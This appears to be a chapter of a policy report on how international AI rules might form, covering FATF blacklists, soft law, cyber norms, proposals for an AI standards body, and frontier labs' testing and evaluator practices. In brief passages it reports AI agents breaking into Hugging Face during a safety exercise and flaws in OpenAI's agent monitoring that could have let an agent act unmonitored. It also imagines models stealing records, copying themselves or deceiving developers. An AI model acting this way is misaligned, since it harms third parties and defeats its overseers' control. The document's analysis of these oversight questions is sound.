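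Researchers disagree about how much a listing costs a country. Morse (2019) found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks moved money out of listed countries. Several other studies found little or no effect, and Lagarda and Verastegui note that the results depend on which countries researchers include and how they define a listing. Their data cover 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list. They estimate that a grey-listing cuts inflows of money by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country with a quarterly GDP of 50 billion dollars, that is a loss of 650 million to 1.3 billion dollars. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the drop reverses when the country leaves the list.

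The lists could still change laws if the sceptics are right about the money, because a finance minister who expects to lose a billion dollars has a reason to act even if she overestimates the loss.

It is less clear whether the new laws changed much else. FATF (2022) reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But 97 per cent of the 120 countries it had assessed had only low or moderate success in getting banks and other businesses to prevent financial crime. About half had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 per cent were applying them with substantial effect. FATF blamed governments for a "tick box" approach.

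The evidence on terrorism is mixed. Morse said that countries that adopt comprehensive laws later suffer fewer and less deadly attacks, but warned that they may also have been taking other precautions. Preliminary doctoral research in Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* found that terrorism was still increasing in listed countries three years later.

The lists also hurt people who had nothing to do with financial crime. For a while, no foreign bank would deal with Nauru or Vanuatu. Just Security reports that grey-listing has led donors to slow or stop payments to projects in Africa. FATF has since urged banks to judge each client's risk separately, but it cannot make them keep an unprofitable customer. If a similar list existed for AI, cautious companies might cut off a listed country's hospitals along with its laboratories.

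Bank regulators had used a similar approach before FATF existed. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. The agreement was not a treaty either, but more than 100 countries eventually wrote the standard into their own rules. American and British regulators had settled on a common approach the year before, and other countries' banks wanted to keep doing business in New York and London.

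### Why governments choose weaker promises

The American law professors Andrew Guzman and Timothy Meyer offered four explanations in *International Soft Law* (2010) for why states would deliberately make promises that are not legally binding.

Some rules need no legal force. If two countries both gain from using the same format for reporting AI incidents, a non-binding declaration works as well as a treaty.

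The second explanation is that punishing a breach adds to the states' joint losses. A state that breaks a treaty damages its reputation, but the victim gains nothing from that damage, whereas a fine could be paid to the victim. The penalty is therefore a loss to the two states taken together. Suppose a breach leaves Arden and Belmore jointly 10 worse off, and the offender loses a further 4 if the rule was in a treaty but only 1 if it was in a declaration. If the chance of a breach is 30 per cent under a declaration, the expected joint loss is 0.3 × 11 = 3.3. If a treaty cut the chance to 20 per cent, the loss would be 0.2 × 14 = 2.8, so the treaty would be better. If it cut the chance only to 27 per cent, the loss would be 0.27 × 14 = 3.78, so the states should choose the declaration.

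But if a breach could be disastrous, a treaty would be worth having even if it deterred only a few breaches. If a breach did joint damage of 100 instead of 10, the expected loss would be 0.3 × 101 = 30.3 under the declaration and 0.27 × 104 = 28.08 under the treaty. By this reasoning, governments should accept soft law for most AI standards but want a treaty for the most dangerous training runs.

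Guzman and Meyer's third explanation is that soft law is easier to change, especially for powerful states that want to adjust a rule without getting everyone's consent. This fits FATF's quick response in 2001. The fourth concerns bodies such as the UN's human rights committees, whose opinions are not binding but influence how people interpret binding treaties. States that want stronger rules can get some of them this way, even if other states would never have agreed to amend the treaty.

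Governments may also prefer soft law because a treaty is hard to get through a parliament. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Soft law also keeps governments in charge. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that companies and campaigners take part in AI diplomacy, but that states still set the agenda and decide what goes into the resulting soft law.

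### The UN's norms for cyberspace

FATF's founders were mostly allies, so the United Nations' norms for cyberspace are a better test of whether rivals can make rules without a treaty. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, among other things, states should not attack one another's critical infrastructure or computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for cyberattacks. They should also help one another on request and report software vulnerabilities responsibly.

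The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recounts what followed. The next group of experts failed to agree in 2017, partly because of disputes over self-defence and the laws of war. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two competing processes, one sponsored by Russia and open to every member, the other backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021. A permanent UN mechanism has since replaced the Russian-sponsored process, but the norms are still voluntary.

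States have broken the norms in serious ways. In December 2015, the month in which the General Assembly endorsed them, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, which the United States and Britain also blamed on Russia, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the United States was placing code in Russia's power grid. In 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese hackers had hidden in US energy, water and transport networks.

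Nobody can say how often states have kept the norms, because governments rarely announce that they have decided against a cyberattack. Some of these cases may not have been violations. The norm on infrastructure covers intentional damage that breaches international law, so a state could argue that hidden code does not count as damage until somebody uses it.

The norms have somewhat influenced how governments respond to cyberattacks. After Iranian hackers disrupted Albania's public services in 2022, Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, and the White House condemned Iran, citing the norm against damaging critical infrastructure. Iran denied responsibility and did not claim a right to attack. Governments came to talk about poison gas in a similar way, though they have shown much less restraint with cyberattacks.

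The Indian Express article concludes that norms without enforcement still "build habits of consultation and a common language", but that AI may not leave time for another decade of talks. The first claim seems a little generous, given what happened in Ukraine. But a treaty with the same eleven norms would probably have done no better. The UN Charter, itself a treaty, already forbade Russia to use force against Ukraine. A cyber treaty would have needed a way to find hidden code and prove quickly who had put it there, and no government has offered to let inspectors look.

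### Human control over weapons

Armies can also change a norm by using a weapon, without anyone writing or debating a rule. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist who studies autonomous weapons, thinks they have changed norms about human control over the use of force in this way.

Diplomats in Geneva have discussed since 2014 how much control people should keep over weapons that can select and attack targets. Many governments like the phrase "meaningful human control" but have not agreed on what it requires. Meanwhile, armies have used air defence systems such as the American Patriot for decades. These systems can detect a target, classify it and, in some settings, fire at it with very little human input.

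In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Tom Watts examined the history of these systems and found that as the machines took over more of the work, the operators' role shrank to supervising and approving. An operator might not understand why the system had classified an object as hostile, might lack other information about it, and might have only seconds to overrule the system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its American crew was formally in control but had little chance to correct the error, and they fired, killing both airmen.

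Nobody decided that a few seconds' supervision was enough, but Bode argues that repeated use has made this weak form of control seem normal and appropriate. Repeated use also gives governments a reason to keep the standard low, because a strict definition of human control might outlaw weapons they already own.

The argument is more convincing for air defence than for other weapons. A ship's crew under missile attack has no time to deliberate, and governments might accept weak control in that situation without accepting it for a drone that targets people in a town. A practice that nobody has challenged is also not fully a norm, since armies may not expect others to follow it. But it can lower the standard that diplomats can later demand.

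If governments let common practice develop before they negotiate a treaty, as some advise, the result may be a practice that few people would have chosen. For example, if competing AI companies each cut a few days from their safety tests with every new model, very short tests could become normal, even though all the companies would have preferred longer ones if their rivals had agreed to them.

### Trager's proposal for AI

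FATF has become a popular model for AI governance. When the heads of AI companies proposed a standards forum to G7 leaders, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, another financial body without a treaty (Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*). A Brookings article urged the G7 to make any such standards enforceable and cited the G7's founding of FATF as a precedent. Shlomit Wagman argued in Fortune (2026) that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure, whereas states built nuclear weapons at sites that others could identify.

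Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, turned the idea into a detailed proposal in *Foreign Affairs* in December (Trager, 2026). He sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He thinks governments could instead create a standards body within months, through a declaration at a summit or a meeting of ministers. The body would draw on FATF and on the bodies that set standards for aviation and shipping.

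The members would jointly adopt public safety standards. These might ban the development of models that pose serious biological risks, require companies to accept monitoring and outside safety tests, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. Each member would write the standards into its national law. The body would certify the countries that met them and name those that did not.

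Trager proposes enforcing the rules mainly through trade. Members could refuse to import AI products whose supply chains include a badly regulated country, and refuse to sell that country chips, cloud computing or their best models. The Netherlands might withhold the machines that print advanced chips, Germany optical equipment, and South Korea memory chips. He expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do.

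The proposal avoids one of the hardest problems with a treaty, because checking whether American law requires companies to report incidents doesn't require inspecting a laboratory. But FATF's own figures show that the existence of a law can be a poor guide to what happens in practice. Trager also proposes collecting data from cloud companies and having leading developers share information. This would help monitor commercial training runs, but probably not a secret run in a government's own data centre.

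### Whether chips work like dollars

FATF's lists matter because banks almost everywhere need to make payments in dollars, and a bank that mishandles a risky client could lose that ability. Trager's proposal depends on AI technology giving its suppliers similar power.

| What suppliers could withhold | Who controls most of it | When a country would feel the loss | How it might cope |
|---|---|---|---|
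| Dollar payments | Large banks that answer to American regulators | At the next payment | Cash, cryptocurrency, informal transfers |
| Advanced chips | Companies in a few countries, including the United States and Taiwan | When it needs more or better chips | Smuggling, making its own, renting chips abroad |
| Cloud computing | Mostly American companies | At once | Chinese providers, its own data centres |
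| Frontier models used online | American and Chinese companies | At once | Models it can download and run itself |

Chips are a weaker tool than dollars in one way, because a country that already has chips can keep using them. A company doesn't need an intermediary like a bank to use the computers on its own premises. Cloud computing is more like banking, since the provider can cut off a customer at any time.

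China has been preparing for this kind of pressure for years. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that American export controls moved chip-making capability to Chinese companies instead of stopping it. Within a year of tighter controls, SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. This may overstate the failure of the controls, since making some chips for phones is much easier than making enough for the largest AI data centres. *Op-Ed* (2026) summarises an article in which the journalist Sebastian Mallaby says Chinese companies have also avoided the controls by renting data centres abroad. This works for now, but it makes those companies dependent on foreign owners, and the members of a standards body could tell those owners to stop renting to them.

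Countries that fell out with the body could turn to China for help. Ramos reports in *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* that Chinese models that anyone can download already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and that China has founded its own AI organisation with 38 countries. FATF never faced such a rival, because no other currency could replace the dollar.

The United States would be even harder to pressure. It controls much of the technology that the body would threaten to withhold, and the other suppliers, such as Taiwan and South Korea, rely on it for their defence. It also wants to sell more AI abroad. Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes a government programme to promote American AI exports. But other countries can offer American companies customers. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that India, Japan, Brazil, the EU and others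 could together make access to their markets conditional on safety tests and audits (PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026)). The US government might respond with tariffs, but companies that had spent heavily on new models would find it costly to lose so many buyers.

Financial lists have rarely included powerful countries. FATF has never listed the United States, although Morse notes that gaps in American law on trusts and property help people hide money there. In 2019 the European Commission proposed its own list, which included Saudi Arabia and four American territories, but EU governments unanimously rejected it. Unlike FATF, an AI standards body would most need to influence the two countries best able to ignore it.

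Listing might do more good with countries other than the United States and China. If those two adopted strict rules for their own reasons, companies would be tempted to move their riskiest work to a country without any. That country would probably depend on imported chips and foreign cloud services, so the threat of a listing could be effective. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a similar use of FATF-style monitoring, perhaps with limits on access to AI where regulation was poor.

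A declaration would also leave the trade limits open to legal challenge. Members of the World Trade Organization have promised by treaty not to discriminate among one another, and a summit declaration cannot cancel that promise. They could invoke the national security exception, but a listed country might dispute this and retaliate. The Montreal Protocol put its trade restrictions in the treaty itself, so states that joined had at least consented to them. An AI standards body could start without a treaty but might still need one once it began to punish countries that had never agreed to its rules.

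## The common practice that frontier AI already has

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its new family of models, to a small group of partners. The American government had asked it to start with a limited release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI had already tested the models for dangerous abilities and compared the results with thresholds in its published policy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had examined the most capable of them. OpenAI published a fuller report on 9 July, although no federal law required the limited release, the testing or the reports.

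If treaties mostly record what states and companies already do, six practices are candidates for an AI treaty: testing for dangerous capabilities, publishing safety thresholds, giving outside evaluators access, reporting serious incidents, setting compute thresholds in law, and withholding a model from release.

### Testing and published thresholds

Before a release, the leading Western developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Each developer compares the results with its safety framework, which lists the abilities it considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in the family "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for AI self-improvement. OpenAI added safeguards because of the High ratings, and then released the models.

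Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first frameworks in 2023 and 2024. The idea spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds for severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, when METR updated its comparison of the frameworks.

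Legislators have since made part of the Seoul pledge compulsory. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027. Both laws codified an existing practice, but each company still chooses its own thresholds.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on testing. It requires adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, for models it classes as carrying systemic risk. A code of practice details how to do this. However, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* explains that the code binds only companies that sign it, and that signing creates no legal presumption of compliance with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and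 security.

Chinese regulators also require checks before release, but mainly for illegal and politically sensitive content. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. China also requires labels on synthetic content, according to The Indian Express. Some Chinese developers share the Western concerns. Zhipu AI joined the Seoul pledge, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with its own thresholds in 2025. But none of the twelve companies in METR's comparison was Chinese.

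Companies can also change their frameworks whenever they like. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Armies have often treated the laws of war similarly, keeping a rule as long as the enemy does. Such conditional commitments can sustain a norm if every developer expects the others to be careful, but they can also lead developers to lower their safeguards to match the least careful one.

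### Admitting outside evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to share their models with the US government's testing body, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). In June 2026, President Trump invited all frontier developers to submit models for government review up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, though an earlier draft of his order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

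Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House decided not to publish the framework for these reviews. Only selected companies know the details. For everyone else, the framework fails Fuller's criterion of promulgation, and other governments can hardly copy or enforce a standard they have not read.

Private evaluators have gained more access, on varying terms. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. But METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 that June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

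On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House, publicly pledging the companies to outside evaluation. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and have a board committee oversee these measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his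 ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Within two months, Anthropic and OpenAI had put the pledge into practice in quite different ways. Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can tell readers what kind of material it left out.

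OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on 16 November. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, points out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

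It is also unclear how independent embedded evaluators are. Anthropic's first was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the laboratory they examine.

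No comparable arrangement is known in China. Outsiders can still test many Chinese models, because developers often publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The American government's testing body did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025. But outsiders can't use the weights to examine how a company monitors its unreleased models, which is the job of the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI.

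### Reporting incidents

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents that had acted against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Developers in other industries often hide failures like these, so the disclosures are some evidence of a shared expectation that companies should disclose them. They are weaker evidence of a shared rule, because the legal duties differ in what they cover and how fast a company must act.

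| Jurisdiction | What a company has to report | When |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice adds deadlines for signatories |
| California | "Critical safety incidents" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, from 2027 | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours |
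| China | Serious cybersecurity incidents, under general rules for network operators | Within hours |

Suppose a model under test breaks into another company's server and copies its customer records, but nobody is hurt. A developer in the EU would probably have to report this, since the theft affects people's privacy. A developer in California might not have to, because most of the state's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is for a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of a catastrophe. In China, the duty to report would fall most clearly on the company whose server the model broke into. Governments would therefore count different events even if every company reported honestly.

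### Compute thresholds

The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue that it does not. California and South Korea set their thresholds at 10²⁶, but South Korea also requires that the model be state of the art and pose a severe enough risk. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but falls below the thresholds in California and South Korea. If the largest training runs tripled in size every year, they would take about two years to grow from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations.

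Existing law also answers some of the questions about what counts as one training run. The EU's legislators wrote that the total computation should include fine-tuning before release and the generation of synthetic training data. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, but does not mention synthetic data.

The difference could matter under a treaty. Suppose a company spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on a model's initial training, 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10²⁵ on having an older model write training data. The European method gives a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, while leaving out the synthetic data gives 9 × 10²⁵. If Arden and Belmore had agreed on a cap of 10²⁶ but counted in these two ways, they would disagree about whether the model exceeded it. One sentence in an annex could fix this, and the drafters would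 have two existing laws to work from.

These laws require anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold to test, publish and report, but none of them forbids the training. China's rules depend on what a service does and whom it reaches, not on a compute threshold.

### Holding a model back

A training cap would require companies to hold back, and of their existing practices, this one has the shortest record. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026 after the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to selected partners because the government asked it to. OpenAI later announced in *Pacing our model development* that it had paused its largest planned run of one kind of training, while smaller runs and customer products continued.

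These cases show that a leading developer can slow down without collapsing, but not that it would stay slow if a rival caught up. No law specified how long either company should wait or what conditions had to hold before it went ahead, and outsiders could not easily tell a pause for safety from one caused by a shortage of chips.

Chinese regulators can delay a public AI service until its developer has passed an assessment and registered. But a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot recall them, so it cannot release the model gradually as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

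### What twenty other jurisdictions have written down

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, but a widely adopted treaty would also need support from the governments of countries without any. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, from Brazil and Kenya to Japan, in June and July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, banning uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

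The researchers found 382 provisions in 101 documents, and 205 absences. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22 per cent, were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil had more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own.

Very few provisions dealt with what a frontier model can do. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 banned a use of AI, 13 a harmful outcome and 24 a capability. Only about a fifth of the capability bans, or roughly five across all twenty jurisdictions, were binding. No prohibition set a level of capability at which it took effect. The researchers found one ban concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities.

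Sixteen jurisdictions have a total of 136 provisions on testing, but 90 of them allow or require self-assessment, and only six are in binding law. Just two of those six, in the EU and South Korea, require the company that built a model to test it. (The paper's abstract says that only the EU does so, which seems to conflict with its own account of South Korea.) Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

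Official documents also address the same risk in very different ways. On loss of control, ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates reject AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. New South Wales wants limits on self-replication and a working kill switch. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code sets out when companies should not proceed. If a model copied itself to another server without harming or deceiving anyone, it would alarm officials in New South Wales, but the UAE documents might not rule it out. The fictional Arden and Belmore had this difficulty with the same phrase.

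People can feel more strongly bound by a rule than its legal form suggests. Japan had no binding provisions in the data, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The study also left out military rules and voluntary company pledges. It counted what governments had written and did not examine what companies did.

### Pledges and conduct

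American companies made an earlier set of promises to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent. These scores partly measure secrecy, because a company that guarded its weights well but did not disclose it would have scored badly. But secrecy also matters for a norm, because other developers cannot rely on a practice if they cannot see it.

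The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). This legal risk gives pledges some force, but it also gives companies a reason to word them vaguely.

Outside evaluators have examined safety practices at two companies directly instead of relying on public statements. In the summer of 2026, one researcher each from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent take hundreds of actions unmonitored. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws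 in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR also found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in a similar three-week exercise.

These reviews show that a company can have a monitoring system that does not work, much as FATF found with countries' laws against money laundering. They do not show that Anthropic and OpenAI are worse than their competitors. Outsiders know about these faults because the two companies allowed outside review, and a laboratory that allows none will have a cleaner public record.

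### Whether any of this is custom

The table applies the two-part test for custom (general practice and a sense of legal duty) to the six practices. The third column lists companies' duties under domestic law, which are the closest thing so far to a sense of legal duty.

| Practice | Is it general? | Who is under a legal duty? | Does China do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Fairly general among leading Western developers, with different tests | Developers under EU and South Korean law | Partly; official checks focus on content |
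| Published frameworks with thresholds | A dozen companies by late 2025, each with its own limits | Large developers in California, and in New York from 2027 | Rarely |
| Access for outside evaluators | A few American companies, on terms they negotiate | Almost nobody | Outsiders can test published weights |
| Reporting serious incidents | Patchy, with different triggers and deadlines | Developers in the EU and California, and in New York from 2027 | Only under general cybersecurity rules |
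| Compute thresholds in law | The EU, South Korea and two American states | Developers above the threshold, who may still train | No |
| Holding back a model | A few recent cases | Nobody, beyond any general duty to manage risk | Regulators can delay a public service |

None of the six practices is close to being customary international law. California's legislators passed their law because they thought it good policy, and no government appears to argue that international law requires any of these practices. The White House accord is evidence against a sense of legal obligation. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's signatories as saying they will act "regardless of whether this is required of companies". The practice of the two most affected states also carries great weight. The American federal government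 has kept its reviews voluntary, and China's official checks cover other things.

Among frontier AI practices, testing before release comes closest to being a norm, which can exist without any sense of legal duty. If a leading American company released a powerful model without any safety tests, its competitors, customers and several governments would demand an explanation. They would find it much harder to object if the company tested the model, found a dangerous ability and released the model with weak safeguards, because nobody has agreed on how much danger is acceptable.

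### Enough to codify, or too easy to reverse

A treaty that only recorded existing practice could still be useful. It could require governments to make their developers test models, publish the results, report incidents and admit evaluators. The drafters could borrow definitions from the EU and California. California turned part of the Seoul pledge into law within about sixteen months, and the White House accord suggests that governments might later turn its four steps into law too. Companies that already meet these requirements would also gain if the treaty imposed the same costs on their rivals. Downs and colleagues would call such a treaty shallow, since it would change little for the leading Western developers. But it could still build the kind of routine that nuclear inspectors had before the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

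Competition could, however, undo most of this common practice before diplomats agree on a draft treaty. OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival does, and Apollo's first assignment there lasts only four months. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that Trump officials had distrusted the leading outside evaluators before the president endorsed their work in September. The government could change its mind again. Even the EU has removed the European Commission's power to extend its code to companies that have not signed.

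The second reading is compatible with the first, and it is a reason to write the procedures down soon, while companies still follow them. A treaty on procedures would also have the most existing practice behind it. There is almost no practice to support a training cap, since neither the United States nor China is known to have set a maximum size for its own companies' models.

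## What AI treaty-making has produced so far

Governments have written one treaty specifically about AI. It sets no limit on training runs and requires no tests for dangerous capabilities, and in September 2026, two years after it opened for signature, it still bound nobody. Outside the treaty that autumn, twenty-two leaders called for control of frontier models, the United States and China agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and a UN arms conference decided to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons.

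None of these steps has produced a binding rule yet, but they are still useful evidence. Governments took them with very little common practice to codify, so if negotiation can create shared rules from almost nothing, there should be some early signs by now.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states best known for the European Court of Human Rights, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, the drafting took two years and involved the European Union and eleven non-member states, including the United States and the Vatican. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This includes protecting their elections and giving people a remedy if an AI system violates their rights.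 Parties can adapt these measures to the severity and likelihood of harm, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*.

The convention's strictest duties apply to governments' own use of AI. Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* notes that the convention covers public bodies and companies working on their behalf, and treats other businesses differently. A government only has to "address" the risks from those other businesses, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking other measures, and it declares which it has chosen. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and a party may also exempt activities that protect its national security, as long as those activities respect international law.

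Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expected these exemptions to limit the convention's effect but counted its flexible, technology-neutral principles as a strength. The negotiating forum may explain some of these features. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Council of Europe setting affected how the treaty deals with public authorities and private companies.

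The convention would have made little difference to the best-known AI incident of 2026. In July, hundreds of AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. Even if the convention had been in force and the United States had been a party, the US government would only have had to address the risk in a way it chose, because OpenAI was not acting on its behalf. The convention also leaves out most research and development on systems that are not yet in use. It does cover testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but lawyers could argue about whether a break-in at a technology company qualifies.

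The negotiators drafted the treaty this way because they were addressing biased benefit decisions and manipulated elections, for which human rights law already had standards. As a result, the one treaty on AI contains almost nothing on the four norms that a training cap would need, beyond the general duty to keep agreements.

### What two years of signatures have changed

By September 2026, only the European Union had ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council member states. The EU is not a member, so three of the remaining four had to come from states that are. The convention then enters into force after a waiting period of at least three months. If four states had ratified on 10 December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027. The Montreal Protocol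 took about sixteen months from signature to entry into force.

Portfolio's article draws on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It is hard law in form because it is a treaty and not a declaration, but so far it works mainly as a way for governments to express support. A government that signs can present itself as a backer of the first binding treaty on AI without having to change its laws straight away. Jimoh thinks signing still matters, because signatories must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while they decide whether to ratify.

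His account suggests two reasons for the delay. Ratification may require a parliamentary vote, a legal review and new domestic rules, which take time even when a government is willing. Governments may also be wary of the conference of the parties, which will interpret the convention once it is in force, monitor how states apply it and perhaps develop common expectations over time. The conference could not punish anyone, but a government that treats AI as a matter of industrial or military strength might still prefer not to have it.

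The AI convention is unratified, so it has only its text and no working treaty body. This is a serious gap, because brief treaty texts have become shared rules in large part through bodies such as the ozone conference.

The signatures do not seem to have changed much law. The EU is the clearest case of a signatory with strict rules, but the European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, two months before ministers adopted the convention. The EU intends to carry out the convention mainly through that act and other existing laws. The Parliament later backed ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, knowing that the EU had already passed most of the laws it needed to comply. This fits the pattern Downs and colleagues described, in which a government joins a treaty that requires what it already does.

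North Macedonia is a small piece of evidence on the other side. Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција* reports that when the country signed, its government announced a review of national law before ratification, followed by changes to bring the law into line. The justice minister, Igor Filkov, welcomed the freedom to fit the measures to the country's institutions. Reform is supposed to follow the promise, as it did for some of the countries that accepted the IMF's Article VIII. If the review leads to a new law, signing will have had some effect, though perhaps mostly on states that lacked AI rules and wanted a model to copy.

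A voluntary pledge had more effect over a similar period. California soon turned part of the companies' Seoul promises into law, while the US signature of the convention has led to nothing comparable. The comparison is a little unfair, because California's legislators had their own reasons to act and the pledge dealt with the risks they were worried about. But it counts against the idea that standards are adopted because of their legal form.

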